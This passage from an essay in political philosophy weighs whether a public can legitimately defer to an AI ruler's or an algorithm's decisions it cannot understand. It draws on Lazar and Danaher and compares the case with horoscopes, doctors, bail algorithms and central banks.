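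By this standard, much of what is wrong with the yogurt's rule is that the government gave it power without asking the public, and that nobody can appeal its decisions or remove it. A yogurt that ruled by simple arithmetic would be open to the same objections. Conversely, citizens could vote to follow a formula that none of them understood, and keep the right to vote again the next year.

Lazar imagines a person who makes every decision by her horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He thinks she is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right, and that the same is true of a community that deliberately relies on decisions it can't understand. He presents this as a matter of degree, since nobody understands everything that affects them. The comparison is a little unfair to a good adviser, because a horoscope succeeds only by luck. Someone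 who follows a reliable doctor's orders has a good reason for her choices, even if she doesn't understand the doctor's reasoning.

Most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a weaker one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Governments often lack all three. When a judge refuses to release a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. The government in the story had no trial of the debt formula and little reason to assume that the yogurt shared its interests.

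However, citizens already defer to experts, and most don't find this illegitimate. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher accepts that this is how things are, but calls it a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can. He also fears that it will stop working if the gap between those who control the systems and everyone else keeps growing.

The comparison with experts is a good answer to the claim that every citizen must understand every decision, but it is less helpful when no human understands the decision. Voters who can't judge a central bank can listen to economists who disagree with it, and they can elect a government that will replace its governor. If no economist can assess a superintelligence's formula, voters can only elect a government that will drop it. Even that may not help much if the formula is fragile. A parliament could have the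 legal right to cancel the plan in its fifth year and not dare to, because stopping might leave the country like the city with its streets closed and too few buses.
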